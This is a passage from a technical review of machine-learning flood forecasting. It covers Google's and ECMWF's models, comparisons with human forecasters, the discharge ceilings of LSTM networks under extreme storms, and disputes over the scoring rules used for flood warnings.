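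The accuracy scores in the preprint therefore don't quite apply to the number the public sees. They also don't measure whether the distribution is calibrated. Cohen and colleagues say they used only a few measures to keep the study manageable, and they invite others to apply different ones to the published model runs.

Three sets of comments in the open review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* asked for more than the paper provided. Wenzhong Li, one of the two referees, pointed out that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) can't be used to evaluate a probabilistic forecast, and suggested checking how often the observed flow falls inside the predicted bands. Li also asked for results on flood peaks, arguing that flood managers care about the height and timing of the peak, which a score dominated by ordinary days hardly reflects. Li thought Google had tested only the streamflow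 component of a warning system but described it as the whole system.

Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, made the most detailed requests. They noted that the 2024 paper had scored floods with return periods of 1, 2, 5 and 10 years, but the new one reported no scores for flood events. They asked for the errors in the size and timing of peak flow, and for counts of misses and false alarms. They also suggested that Google either test the whole distribution for calibration or present the system as effectively single-value and explain why it trains on a distribution.

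If an agency is going to publish only one number, training a network to predict a distribution and then discarding most of it may be the wrong way to get that number. Konold and Schulz cite a 2022 benchmark by Klotz and colleagues in which a network trained to give one value predicted extreme flows better than the means of mixture distributions like Google's did.

They also doubted that the training gives floods enough weight. Google's network learns by maximizing the probability it assigns to the flows that occurred, averaged over all days. In 40 years of daily data, four ten-year floods lasting a day each make up four of about 14,600 days. A badly missed flood counts for more than an ordinary day, but the network can improve its average a great deal without predicting floods any better.

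Konold and Schulz proposed testing the bands by counting how often the highest flow within a day exceeds the forecast's upper quantiles. The model predicts daily averages, but on a small, fast river the peak may last only an hour. So a band that is perfectly calibrated for the daily average could still be too low to include the peak that floods a house.

The bands may also be too narrow for forecasts several days ahead. Archives of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts begin around 2012 and those of GraphCast around 2016, so for earlier years Google trained the network on reconstructed past weather instead. Both Li and the Vienna commenters asked for evidence that the two kinds of data are similar enough. If they aren't, the network may have learned to be too confident about day seven, because it often saw nearly correct weather for that day during training. Testing the bands separately for each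 lead time would show whether this happened.

The other referee, Dai Yamazaki, said that the new scores' better correlation with the observed flow may mean better timing, which is valuable for a warning, but that GraphCast also makes the forecasts vary less than they should, which may make peaks too low. Yamazaki asked Google at least to acknowledge that the evaluation doesn't cover misses, false alarms or peak discharge. Cohen and colleagues had not replied in the discussion as of 3 November 2026.

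Konold and Schulz believed that Google could run most of these tests with data it had already released. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the distribution is bad. But there is also no published evidence that version 2's probabilities are good, so an agency that wanted to put them in a warning would have to check them itself.

### AIFL, a single-value network by design

ECMWF's AIFL is a standard LSTM that predicts one value per day rather than a distribution. Taccari and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a simple baseline that other groups could reproduce. They focused on the training, which has one stage on reconstructed weather and another on real forecasts. The second stage used only 2,010 of the 18,588 sites because few of the discharge records continue into the years with suitable forecasts. It also used only one-day-ahead forecasts, so the network has not learned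 how forecast errors grow over a week.

To find out whether two stages were better than one, the team scored alternative versions with the modified Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines three comparisons between predicted and observed flow:

KGE′ = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation, β is the ratio of the predicted to the observed average, and γ is the same ratio for relative variability. A perfect forecast scores 1. Two-stage training gave a median score of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a network trained only on forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of forecasts and reconstructions.

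The second stage mostly helped the rivers with the worst forecasts. Some of them improved so much that the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.44, even though the median fell slightly. On 23% of the rivers, the score fell by more than 0.1. This trade-off may be reasonable for a system meant to give as many places as possible a usable forecast, but it's a poor one for a town on a river where the forecast got worse.

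AIFL's results on large floods provide little support for the idea that a simple alert is better than no alert. In the 2021–2024 test, it detected no floods with a return period of 20 years or more, whether the team used flood levels from the model or from the gauges. The paper's conclusion mentions detecting a third of 50-year floods, but its results show zero. AIFL's true ability may be somewhat better, because such floods are rare in a test of under four years and the team counted a hit only if the forecast had the right day. Still, a town that relied on AIFL would probably have had no alert for the most serious floods.

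In an ECMWF blog post of August 2026, Taccari and colleagues describe the network as conservative and report zero false alarms for all return periods up to 50 years. According to the paper, about 15% of the network's alerts for floods with return periods of 1.5 to 5 years were false when the team used the network's own flood levels. For rarer floods, the false-alarm rate and the share of floods detected were both zero.

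The paper attributes the low peaks to training with squared error, which also produced the forecast of 30 for the ten storms. On average, the network's 10-year and 20-year flood levels were about 90% of those from the gauges, and for roughly an eighth of the rivers they were closer to two thirds. Comparing forecasts with the network's own levels corrects for a consistent underestimate, but it can't detect a flood that the network failed to distinguish from an ordinary storm.

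ECMWF plans to move beyond single-value forecasts. The blog post announces probabilistic outputs for AIFL, and Taccari's slides from February 2026 describe plans for both a probabilistic global model and a system that runs the network once for every member of ECMWF's weather ensemble. The ensemble would be the smaller change because it could use the existing network, but that network tends to predict peaks too low and would process every member. Training the network to predict a distribution would address the low peaks more directly, and Taccari and colleagues expect it could help detect rare floods.

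## The case for leaving warnings to forecasters and local models

Any flood forecast, even one with a probability, can be badly wrong if its data are wrong. Suppose debris jams a gauge upstream of the town that floods at 5.0 metres, and the gauge keeps reporting the morning's level while the river rises. A neural network that starts from that reading might forecast a crest of 4.2 metres, with a 90% band from 3.9 to 4.5. A forecaster who sees one flat line among several rising ones will suspect the gauge, ignore it and estimate the crest from the rain and the neighboring gauges.

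The uncertainty band can't reveal a broken gauge, because the network learned how wide to make the band from past errors, and nearly all of those occurred while the gauges worked. The band might still be well calibrated overall. A calibrated 90% band misses about 20 times in 200 forecasts, so two misses due to broken gauges would hardly affect the count. A biased rain forecast causes a similar problem. If every member of a weather ensemble puts a storm 50 kilometres too far north, the resulting flood forecasts may agree closely but place the flood in the wrong valley.

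Software can catch some of these faults. A simple rule could flag any gauge whose reading hasn't changed during six hours of heavy rain. It's harder to write rules in advance for everything a forecaster might learn during a storm, such as a levee breach upstream or a dam operator's decision to release water.

Some hydrologists want trained forecasters, using river models calibrated for their own basins, to stay in charge of flood warnings. Tran and colleagues argue for this in their paper on warnings and decision-making. They say the US National Weather Service's regional River Forecast Centers consistently do better than the automated National Water Model because staff at the centers watch the models and correct them by hand. They would give AI the routine computation and monitoring and keep the critical judgments for experts. They also ask for probabilistic forecasts, so an agency could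 accept their argument and still publish probabilities.

### Forecasters against machine learning in California

Researchers have mostly tested neural networks against simplified models or simulations of past floods. A network that does well in these tests might still be less accurate than a working forecast office. The hydrologists who reassessed Google's first model have called for local benchmarks. In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the first comparison with an operational system, run by the California Nevada River Forecast Center. They used the center's river forecasts for 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours, according to the science magazine Eos.

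The test favored the machine-learning models by giving them data on the rain that actually fell, which they wouldn't have in live use. The center's forecasters had only biased weather forecasts. The center still did better in both general forecasts and flood alerts, and its accuracy declined more slowly at longer lead times. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise with keeping the forecasts reliable even when the rain input was inaccurate.

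Accounts differ on the shortest lead times. Eos reports that the models could do better than the center there, although their accuracy fell quickly. *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting*, a summary on PreventionWeb, says that the center did better at every lead time. A model that starts from the latest gauge reading would be hard to beat an hour ahead because most rivers change little in that time, but an hour is rarely enough to evacuate a town.

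The study's abstract calls the center's lead consistent, which describes how regularly the center did better, not the size of its lead. *Community HydroAgent* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that forecasters outperform LSTMs and other deep networks working alone.

It is also unclear how much of the center's success comes from its river model, which is calibrated to local basins, and how much comes from the forecasters who correct it. Scoring the model without their corrections would show this. If most of the advantage came from the model, an agency could keep most of it with fewer forecasters.

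### A network that did better after the first day

McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the University of Minnesota reached a different result in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*. They compared their neural network with official National Weather Service forecasts, which expert forecasters make with a physics-based model. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. On this evidence, a town that can evacuate in six hours should wait for the forecasters, while a hospital that needs two days should use the network.

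The forecaster and the network used the same imperfect rain forecast, so neither had better information about future rain. This detail comes from an earlier version of the paper, McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues' *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*.

The network automates part of what a forecaster does. When a conventional model disagrees with the gauge, a forecaster may change the model's estimate of soil moisture or snow until the two match. Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems*, explain how the network makes a similar adjustment:

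1. Three LSTMs read six months of past weather and measured flow. They work at different time steps, because surface runoff can change within hours, soil moisture builds up over weeks and snow accumulates over months.
2. The network combines their output into a set of numbers that represents the current state of the basin.
3. Another LSTM starts from that state, reads the forecast rain and temperature, and predicts the flow every six hours for the next seven days.
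4. When new gauge readings arrive, the network recalculates the state and makes a new forecast.

The knowledge in "knowledge-guided" lies mainly in this separation of fast and slow processes. Nothing in the design forces the network to conserve water.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the design on 14 catchments served by the Weather Service's North Central River Forecast Center. They used the NSE to compare it with simpler networks and with the agency's river model run without a forecaster.

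| Model | Recent gauge readings | Mean NSE |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service river model | No | 0.53 |
| LSTM | No | 0.62 |
| LSTM with recent flow | Yes | 0.73 |
| Knowledge-guided network | Yes | 0.79 |

Recent gauge readings improved the LSTM's score by 0.11, and the special design added another 0.06. The river model scored lowest on average, although it beat the plain LSTM in five of the 14 catchments. But in another test, forecasters who correct a physics-based model beat the knowledge-guided network for the first half day. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that the forecasters' corrections help a good deal.

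A local river model can also help train a network. Ghosh and colleagues trained their network first on the river model's simulations and then on two years of measurements. It scored 0.77, almost as well as with ten years of measurements. With two years of measurements and no simulations, it scored only 0.58. The Weather Service often needs at least five years of records to calibrate a conventional model, so this approach could bring forecasts sooner to a town that can afford a gauge for only a year or two.

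### Why the comparisons disagree

A third result appears even more favorable to machine learning. *AI Improves the Accuracy, Reliability, and Economic Value of Continental-Scale Flood Predictions* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Errorcastnet, a neural network that learns the errors of the National Water Model and corrects its forecasts. The network also estimates the remaining uncertainty and can produce a nationwide ensemble in minutes. The hybrid was four to six times as accurate as the National Water Model alone, according to *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* (2025), a press release from the American Geophysical Union. The researchers estimated that it increased economic value for decision-makers by over 380%, with the greatest advantage for floods above the 20-year return period.

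| Machine-learning system | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the California study | Forecasts made by people | Forecasters better up to 96 hours ahead, except perhaps at the shortest lead times |
| Minnesota's knowledge-guided network | Forecasts made by people | Forecasters better for 12 to 18 hours, network better afterward |
| National Water Model with Errorcastnet | National Water Model alone | Hybrid better one to ten days ahead |

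The hybrid was tested against a weaker baseline than the other two systems were. It outperformed an automated model that the River Forecast Centers also outperformed, which doesn't show whether it would outperform a forecaster. Large percentage gains are also easier against a poor baseline.

Live gauge data may explain part of why machine learning did better in the Minnesota study than in California, since they improved the LSTM's score so much in the 14 catchments. If only the forecasters can see the live gauges, a comparison measures the value of the gauges as well as the forecasters' skill. Rain data can't explain the difference, because the California models had perfect rain data and still did worse than the forecasts they were compared with. The Minnesota network used the same flawed rain forecasts as the human forecasters and did better than them at longer lead times.

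The result probably depends on the rivers too. The Minnesota network's advantage over an LSTM that also had recent flow data was largest in cold, dry catchments where little of the rain reaches the river. Much of the water there stays in snow and soil for weeks or months, and the network's slower LSTMs can represent it. They help less on a steep river that responds to a storm within hours. The 50 locations are a reasonable sample of rivers, but their forecasters all work in one office.

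The hydrologist Vinh Ngoc Tran led the California study, the work on Errorcastnet and the paper in favor of keeping forecasters in charge. Tran told AGU that a pure AI model's performance on floods is "quite poor". The case for forecasters would be stronger if an independent team repeated the California result. A particularly useful test would be to run the Minnesota network at the same 50 locations, with the gauge readings and rain forecasts that the forecasters had at the time.

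### Making a forecast and supervising one

Hydrologists distinguish between forecasters "in the loop" and "over the loop". A forecaster in the loop runs the model, compares its output with gauge readings, corrects it and issues the forecast. A forecaster over the loop supervises an automated system and intervenes only when necessary.

A forecaster working on the river with the jammed gauge has to look at that river's readings. A supervisor responsible for 300 rivers may never look at them, because a predicted crest of 4.2 metres is below flood level and sets off no alarm. The California result concerns forecasters who take part in making the forecasts, so an agency can't use it to show that occasional supervision is enough.

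Forecasters can use a neural network and still make the forecast themselves. *Operational use of the NASA SPoRT Machine Learning Hydrologic Forecasts* (Welch, Macneil and colleagues, 2024) describes a collaboration in which River Forecast Centers use NASA's LSTM forecasts in their operations. The University of Minnesota team also wants forecasters to use its network.

Yang and colleagues use a large language model to make some of the forecaster's judgments. Their system groups a river's past floods by size and calibrates a conventional river model separately for each group. When a new flood threatens, the language model compares it with similar past events, estimates a range for the peak and the total volume, and uses that range to help choose a calibration. The river model then computes the forecast. A human forecaster has to approve the work at three points before a warning goes out.

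The language model's judgment improved forecasts on the South Yamhill River in Oregon. The median Kling-Gupta efficiency, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.66 without a language model and between 0.72 and 0.75 with the five tested. The system keeps a person in charge, but much of that person's job becomes checking the language model's reasoning.

### Too few forecasters and too little time

Forecasters can protect only the places that have them. Yang and colleagues note that training a forecaster typically takes years of field experience, and that the expertise is personal and hard to pass on. In 2023, the United Nations counted 101 countries with some form of early warning system covering several hazards, so many others had none. Google's forecast may be the only one available where there is no gauge or forecaster.

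Even the United States can't assign a forecaster to every stream. The National Water Model covers over 2.7 million river reaches, compared with a historical network of about 4,000 gauges. If each gauge had its own forecaster, more than 99.8% of those reaches would still depend on the automated model.

Large storms add to forecasters' workload because many rivers rise at once. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) describes the manual adjustments as extremely labor-intensive and difficult to scale up in an emergency. An office that can give each river half an hour on an ordinary day may have only a few minutes for each during a regional flood.

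In the Minnesota comparison, forecasters had their advantage in the first 12 to 18 hours, which would include most flash floods. But if a creek rises within an hour of a cloudburst, a forecaster may not have time to notice the storm, correct the model and issue a warning. An automated alert that a forecaster can cancel may be safer in such cases, even if it's less accurate.

Forecasters also make mistakes. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that stress can worsen people's biases and reduce how much information they can handle. One such bias is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees has too much influence on later judgments. A forecaster who predicted 4.2 metres in the morning may raise the forecast too little in the afternoon, even with good evidence of a larger flood. The National Weather Service had trained forecasters and local models when it issued the 49-foot forecast for Grand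 Forks.

### The forecasters' own uncertainty

The California and Minnesota results show how accurate the forecasters were, but not whether they knew how wrong they might be. An official with a predicted crest of 4.9 metres needs to know how far off that number could be. A forecaster may suspect that a rain forecast is too low and raise the predicted crest by 20 centimetres, but the public sees only the new number. Yang and colleagues observe that these adjustments are largely tacit, which makes their effect hard to evaluate rigorously.

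Forecasters could measure this uncertainty without new technology by writing down a 90% band for the crest before each flood, and the agency could later check whether the bands were calibrated. The same check on a neural network's bands would show which bands were more reliable. Separate checks for nights with failed gauges or biased rain forecasts would test the main claim made for forecasters, but such nights are rare, so a fair comparison could take years.

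The Oregon experiment did something similar for the language model's version of a forecaster's judgment. With a tolerance of 5%, its ranges contained the flood peak in 10 of 14 events and the total volume in 11.

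## Do machine-learning models underestimate the largest floods?

Neural networks often underestimate large floods, as ECMWF's AIFL did and as Baste and colleagues found in Switzerland. Training on squared error explains part of this, as the example of the ten storms showed. Every trained LSTM also has a maximum discharge it can predict, however much rain falls.

### The highest discharge an LSTM can predict

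In its last step, the network multiplies each hidden value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no product can be larger than the size of its weight. This gives the ceiling:

highest discharge = bias + sum of the absolute values of the weights

A network might have two hidden values, with weights of 30 and 40 mm per day and a bias of 5 mm per day. If both hidden values reached their maximum of 1, it would predict 5 + 30 + 40 = 75 mm per day. If a town floods at 80 mm per day, this network can never forecast the flood.

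Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derived this ceiling in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. Three of the four authors work at Google, whose own flood model is an LSTM. The ceiling depends on the weights set in training, so it differs from one network to the next. Nothing in training on one quiet river pushes the weights toward values that could predict a much larger flood, which is one argument for training on many varied basins.

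In practice, a network's predictions stay below its ceiling because its hidden values rarely all reach their extremes at once. If both values in the example reached only 0.8, the prediction would be 61.

A short storm makes this worse. Each day, the network multiplies the new information, which lies between −1 and 1, by a gate of at most 1. One day of rain can therefore add at most 1 to any entry of the memory, whether 100 mm fell or 1,000. An entry that starts at 0 can give a hidden value of at most tanh(1), or 0.76, after one day and tanh(3), or 0.995, after three. If both entries in the example start at 0, the network can't predict more than 58 mm per day after a one-day storm, but it can predict almost 75 after three days of rain.

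### Inserting extreme storms into Swiss records

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs on ten years of records from 196 Swiss catchments and calculated an average prediction ceiling of 73 mm per day. The training records included a flood of 183 mm per day on the Chli Schliere stream, caused by torrential rain in August 2005. In a basin of 100 square kilometres, a flood of that depth would be a flow of about 212 cubic metres per second, and a model with the average ceiling could forecast no more than 84.

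The records contained 66 days above 73 mm per day, about 0.01% of the training data. The networks trained on all of these days 20 times, but their weights were still too small to reproduce them.

The researchers then tested how the networks respond to storms larger than those in the records. They used rainfall estimates from MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, for storms expected once every 50, 100 and 300 years. In 25 catchments with a weather station in or near them, they picked 201 dates with very heavy rain and replaced the measured rain with these larger amounts, spread over one, three or five days.

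The highest discharge the networks predicted was 60 mm per day, after 304 mm of rain in one day at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. The team also tested the networks with 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days in a row. Five such days would bring more rain than Switzerland's wettest station has recorded in a year, but the predicted discharge didn't rise above 60 mm per day.

The networks also responded less and less to additional rain as the storms grew. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow was only 6% higher. Hydrologists would usually expect flow to rise at least as fast as rain, because a larger storm saturates more of the ground and a larger share of the rain runs off. Across the strongest event in each of the 25 catchments, the gap was smaller, with 43% more rain producing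 25% more predicted flow.

The main obstacle was in the networks' gates, rather than in hidden values reaching their limits. During most of the one-day storms, either the gate for new information kept the rain out of the memory or the gate for old information discarded much of what the memory already held. More of the signal got through during three-day storms. Baste and colleagues also counted how many of the 64 hidden values had come within 10% of the extreme. After one-day storms, even the most saturated networks had only about 50% to 75% of their values in that range, and larger storms barely changed the count.

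Nobody knows how high the rivers would have risen in these synthetic storms. The team changed only the rain, not temperature or sunshine, and assumed that rainfall at one station fell across the whole catchment. On the same 201 dates with the measured rain, the LSTMs were slightly more accurate than the benchmark hybrid model, with a typical error of 1.08 mm per day compared with 1.22. The synthetic storms are therefore weaker evidence than the ceiling itself, which was lower than floods that had already happened.

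The ceiling matters most in small, steep, wet basins, where a flood can carry a lot of water per square kilometre. On a large river, even a severe flood amounts to a modest depth of water per day when spread over the whole basin. For the Po, whose basin covers roughly 70,000 square kilometres, a flow of 10,000 cubic metres per second is only about 12 mm per day. If a network underestimates such a flood, the ceiling is unlikely to be the reason.

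### Attempts to raise the ceiling

Baste and colleagues tried giving the network more hidden values, adding records from 531 US catchments, and changing the training so that the single largest error counted extra. They also tested a newer type of LSTM whose gates use an exponential function, which should let more of an extreme storm into the memory.

| Model | Ceiling (mm per day) | Highest prediction in the storm tests | Highest flow in the training data |
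|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 64 hidden values | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM with 256 hidden values | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM with 256 hidden values and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| LSTM with extra penalty for the largest error | 101 | No matching rise | 183 |
| LSTM with exponential gates | 66 | Lower than the first LSTM | 183 |
| Hybrid of an LSTM and a conceptual model | None | 144 | 183 |

Using more hidden values and more data helped most. The highest prediction rose from 33% to 60% of the largest Swiss flood, which is a real gain for a Swiss town. But the US records also contained a larger flood, 299 mm per day on the Medina River in Texas, and the new highest prediction, 110 mm per day, is only 37% of that.

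The extra penalty made predictions less accurate on ordinary days and lowered the median NSE from 0.84 to 0.75. The team also tried replacing the tanh function, which keeps the hidden values between −1 and 1, with one that has no upper limit, but training then became unstable.

The hybrid model avoids the ceiling because its LSTM only sets the parameters for 16 copies of HBV, a conceptual model, and the average of their outputs is the predicted discharge. HBV conserves water, so more rain produces more flow. In the three most responsive catchments, the hybrid's flow rose by 51% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm. This looks more realistic than 6%, although it mostly reflects HBV's equations, in which outflow is proportional to storage. The hybrid's median NSE was 0.79, so choosing it would sacrifice some everyday accuracy for a more plausible response to extreme storms.

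Baste and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because fitting rare floods does little to improve an LSTM's performance in training. These floods may depend on different processes from ordinary high water, such as runoff over the surface instead of through the soil, and learning those processes could make forecasts worse on all the other days. The researchers don't think the problem is inherent in LSTMs and believe that better training could change this trade-off, but their own attempts only reduced the problem.

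Google's first model probably has a higher ceiling than the basic Swiss network because it uses 256 memory cells and was trained on data from thousands of gauges. The ceiling still limits the middle of its predicted distribution, but the upper tail can extend beyond it. Baste and colleagues found in 2026 that such tails include many floods that a single-value forecast misses.

### Training without the large floods

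The Swiss results don't show that older kinds of model forecast real large floods better than machine-learning models do. To compare the two fairly, researchers have left large floods out of the training data for several models and then tested whether the models could predict them.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 US catchments in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained an LSTM only on years in which the highest flow didn't exceed the 5-year level, and tested it on years with larger floods. They calibrated the Sacramento model, a conceptual model, on the same years as the LSTM. They also included the US National Water Model for reference, but couldn't recalibrate it, and its developers had not excluded large floods from its calibration years.

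The paper concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect neural networks to become unreliable in extreme floods. The team later found that its code had mistakenly started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, which put some data in the wrong group. The correction, *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023), changed one important result. For floods above the 25-year level, the National Water Model now did better than the LSTM. The LSTM still did better than the Sacramento model at every flood size.

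Baste and colleagues overstate the correction in their 2026 paper, citing it as showing that a conceptual model did better than the LSTM on the most extreme floods. The model that did better was the National Water Model, which is physics-based and had the advantage in calibration. All the models trained without large floods got worse at a similar rate as the floods grew.

Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM that conserves water. They expected it to handle unprecedented rain better because it must store or release excess water, which an ordinary LSTM can discard. In the original results, it did worse on large floods than the ordinary LSTM. Conserving water can't correct errors in the rain data, and it prevents the network from compensating for them.

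Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, ran a similar test on 531 US basins. They compared an LSTM, a hybrid like the Swiss one and HBV alone, again excluding from the training data every year in which the river passed its 5-year level. The test covered 17,580 flood peaks and 3,429 years of records, counting each basin separately.

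The LSTM had slightly smaller errors for floods up to the 25-year level. Beyond that, it was about as accurate as the hybrid, and for the very largest floods HBV was similar too. For floods above the 50-year level, the typical error of all three was close to 60%. A forecast too low by that much would show 40 mm per day for a river that reached 100. Retraining the models from different random starts changed which one was most accurate, so the small differences between the LSTM and the hybrid are weak evidence that either is better.

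The models failed for different reasons. The LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm per day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. It did especially badly on 100-year floods in a group of wet Pacific Northwest basins, where seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had floods above that limit. HBV and the hybrid have no such limit, but they route all the water through stores that release it gradually, with no fast path for rain that runs straight off the surface. At two Oregon gauges, the river also carried more water than the rain data showed, either because the rain measurements were too low or because snow had melted.

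Part of the 60% error comes from selecting the floods that turned out largest, as in the Swiss test of single-value forecasts. The US test was also harder than real use, because no agency would leave its largest floods out of a model's training data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that leaving them out lowers the LSTM's ceiling. But many rivers have no 100-year flood on record, so no model can train on one there before the first happens, although a network trained on many rivers may have learned from similar floods elsewhere.

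These experiments don't support switching from an LSTM to a conceptual model to predict the largest floods more accurately. Both are likely to underestimate them, and an official who uses either needs to know by how much. The National Water Model did better on the rarest floods, so physics-based models are worth testing further, with every model trained on the same years.

### Google's scoring rules

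A forecast can be too low and still produce a correct warning if the warning level is also low. Nearing and colleagues relied on this when they tested the first version of Google's model. They calculated the 2-year, 5-year and 10-year flood levels twice for each gauge, once from the measured flows and once from the model's simulated flows. They counted a flood as correctly predicted if the measured flow crossed the measured flood level and the simulated flow crossed the simulated flood level within two days of each other.

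Li and colleagues scored the same model again under stricter rules. They counted a prediction as correct only if the river and the model both crossed the same measured level on the same day. They also added 50-year and 100-year floods because they considered a 10-year flood hardly extreme.

Suppose the measured 10-year level at the town is 500 cubic metres per second, and the model, which tends to underestimate flows, has a 10-year level of 400. The river peaks at 520 on Tuesday, but the model predicts a peak of 420 on Thursday.

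- Under Google's rules, the river has crossed 500 and the model has crossed 400 two days later, so this is a hit.
- Under the stricter rules, the model never reached 500, so this is a miss. If it had reached 520 on Thursday, the result would be a miss on Tuesday and a false alarm on Thursday.

Google's rules can also score a perfect forecast as a false alarm. If the river and the model both peak at 450 on the same day, the model has crossed its own level of 400 but the river hasn't crossed 500. The stricter rules correctly count no flood and no warning.

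The choice of rules makes a large difference. The table gives results for estimates of the current day's flow, with floods from all gauges pooled.

| Flood size | Floods caught, Google's rules | Warnings that were right, Google's rules | Floods caught, stricter rules | Warnings that were right, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
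| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Even under Google's own rules, the model missed 66% of 10-year floods, 79% of 50-year floods and 86% of 100-year floods. Disputes about thresholds don't affect these figures. The figures are also for the easiest case, in which the rain has already fallen. Forecasts for later days would add errors from the weather forecast.

The stricter figures are harder to interpret because they reflect changes to both the thresholds and the timing. For 5-year floods, Li and colleagues also tested the timing change alone, requiring predicted and observed floods to fall on the same day but keeping Google's separate thresholds. The median F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. Much of the drop in the table may come from floods that the model predicted a day or two early or late.

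If a model's estimate of today's flow shows a flood two days late, nobody can use it to evacuate. But requiring the model to show the flood on the same day can be too strict. If the river crosses the threshold at 11 p.m. and the model shows it crossing at 1 a.m. the next day, the two-hour error counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A one-day tolerance would avoid this while still rejecting a flood shown two days late.

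### Too low on some rivers and too high on others

By the stricter scores, Google's model often crossed the measured 100-year level, so its problem isn't simply that it predicts too low. A model that did would rarely cross that level, so it would miss many floods but raise few false alarms. For every 100 real floods of that size, Google's model caught about six. If those six made up only 1% of its warnings, it must have issued roughly 600. Rounding makes that figure imprecise, but the warnings clearly outnumbered the floods several times over.

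The most likely explanation is that the model was much too high on some rivers and too low on others. Nearing and colleagues had withheld each test gauge from training, so the network had to estimate the river's size. If it estimated a river at twice its real size, its predictions could cross the measured 100-year level repeatedly. Because Li and colleagues counted all the floods together, a limited number of such gauges could account for a large share of the false alarms. Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a 100-year flood in the data.

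If a model is consistently too high or too low on one river, a few years of measurements there can reveal the error, and forecasters can correct for it. That correction won't work for a model that hardly distinguishes a 50-year storm from a 300-year one. The Swiss storms showed this second fault in a smaller network, but scores that count only hits and misses don't measure how far Google's model has the same fault.

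The scoring used only the middle of each predicted distribution, so a flood counted as predicted, roughly speaking, only if the model gave it more than a 50% chance. A model that gave every 100-year flood a 30% chance the day before would have scored zero, though many officials would have acted on that forecast.

### Whether separate thresholds are fair

Google uses separate thresholds because a river without a gauge has no measured 10-year level, so a warning service there has to compare the model's forecasts with the model's own past output. Testing the model in the same way shows how well that procedure works.

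Li and colleagues accept the use of model-based thresholds to cancel a steady bias, but they object to using this practice as the only evidence that a system gives accurate warnings. They argue that a model has to perform well against measurements on gauged rivers before anyone can trust it on ungauged ones.

That argument is weaker than it appears because Google's test treated every gauged river as ungauged, so the low scores describe rivers whose flow records the model had never seen. Forecasts would probably be better for a town whose gauge was in the training data.

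The objection is stronger when people need to know how large the flood will be. A model-based threshold can show the town that a flood is unusual by the model's standards, but not whether the water will reach the hospital, which depends on the actual flow. Li and colleagues make a similar point against the argument that 10-year floods are enough because aid plans often start at low flood levels. Some plans, including one in Zambia, use a 20-year level, and officials still need to know the size of the flood after a warning to decide whom to evacuate and where to send help.

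The group criticised the Google study more harshly in an earlier conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (Razavi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which said that the study had "multiple critical flaws" that inflated the model's apparent skill. The journal article, which acknowledges feedback from Nearing's team on an earlier version, is more careful about thresholds but still warns that the system could mislead people who use it to decide on evacuations.

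One of Google's main results held under the new scoring. Its model still did better than GloFAS with either kind of threshold, and GloFAS's scores also fell under the stricter rules. That is useful for a town that has only these two systems to choose from, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to base an evacuation on. Li and colleagues note that GloFAS was meant to supplement local warnings, and that models calibrated for one region often do better than global ones.

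### A test that would settle it

The dispute concerns version 1 of Google's model, and the published evaluation of version 2 has no scores for flood events. A decisive test would score the current model against measured flood levels and report results for same-day, one-day and two-day matching side by side. It would also report the error in the height of each peak, because predictions of 490 and 200 both count as misses when the level is 500, even though the first is far more useful.

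The test should separate rivers in the model's training data from rivers outside it. Otherwise a town with a gauge might reject a forecast that works well there, or a town without one might trust scores that don't apply to it. Measured levels are also uncertain for the largest floods. Repeating the scoring with levels 10% higher and lower would show whether errors of that size change the conclusions.

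The model would also need to perform well against the forecasts that each place already uses. Li and colleagues suggest comparing it with regional systems as well as global ones, such as GEOGLOWS and the Hillslope Link Model, which researchers have run across the continental United States. Forecasters in California were a suitable benchmark, but that comparison tested other machine-learning models.

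Local comparisons provide little evidence about the rarest floods. Fifty gauges with ten years of forecasts each should record about 50 floods at or above the 10-year level, but only about five at or above the 100-year level. Recording 100 of the larger floods would take about 10,000 years of forecasts in total, for example 20 years at 500 gauges. A local test could therefore show which system is better for 10-year floods, but researchers will have to combine results from many regions to compare systems on 100-year floods.

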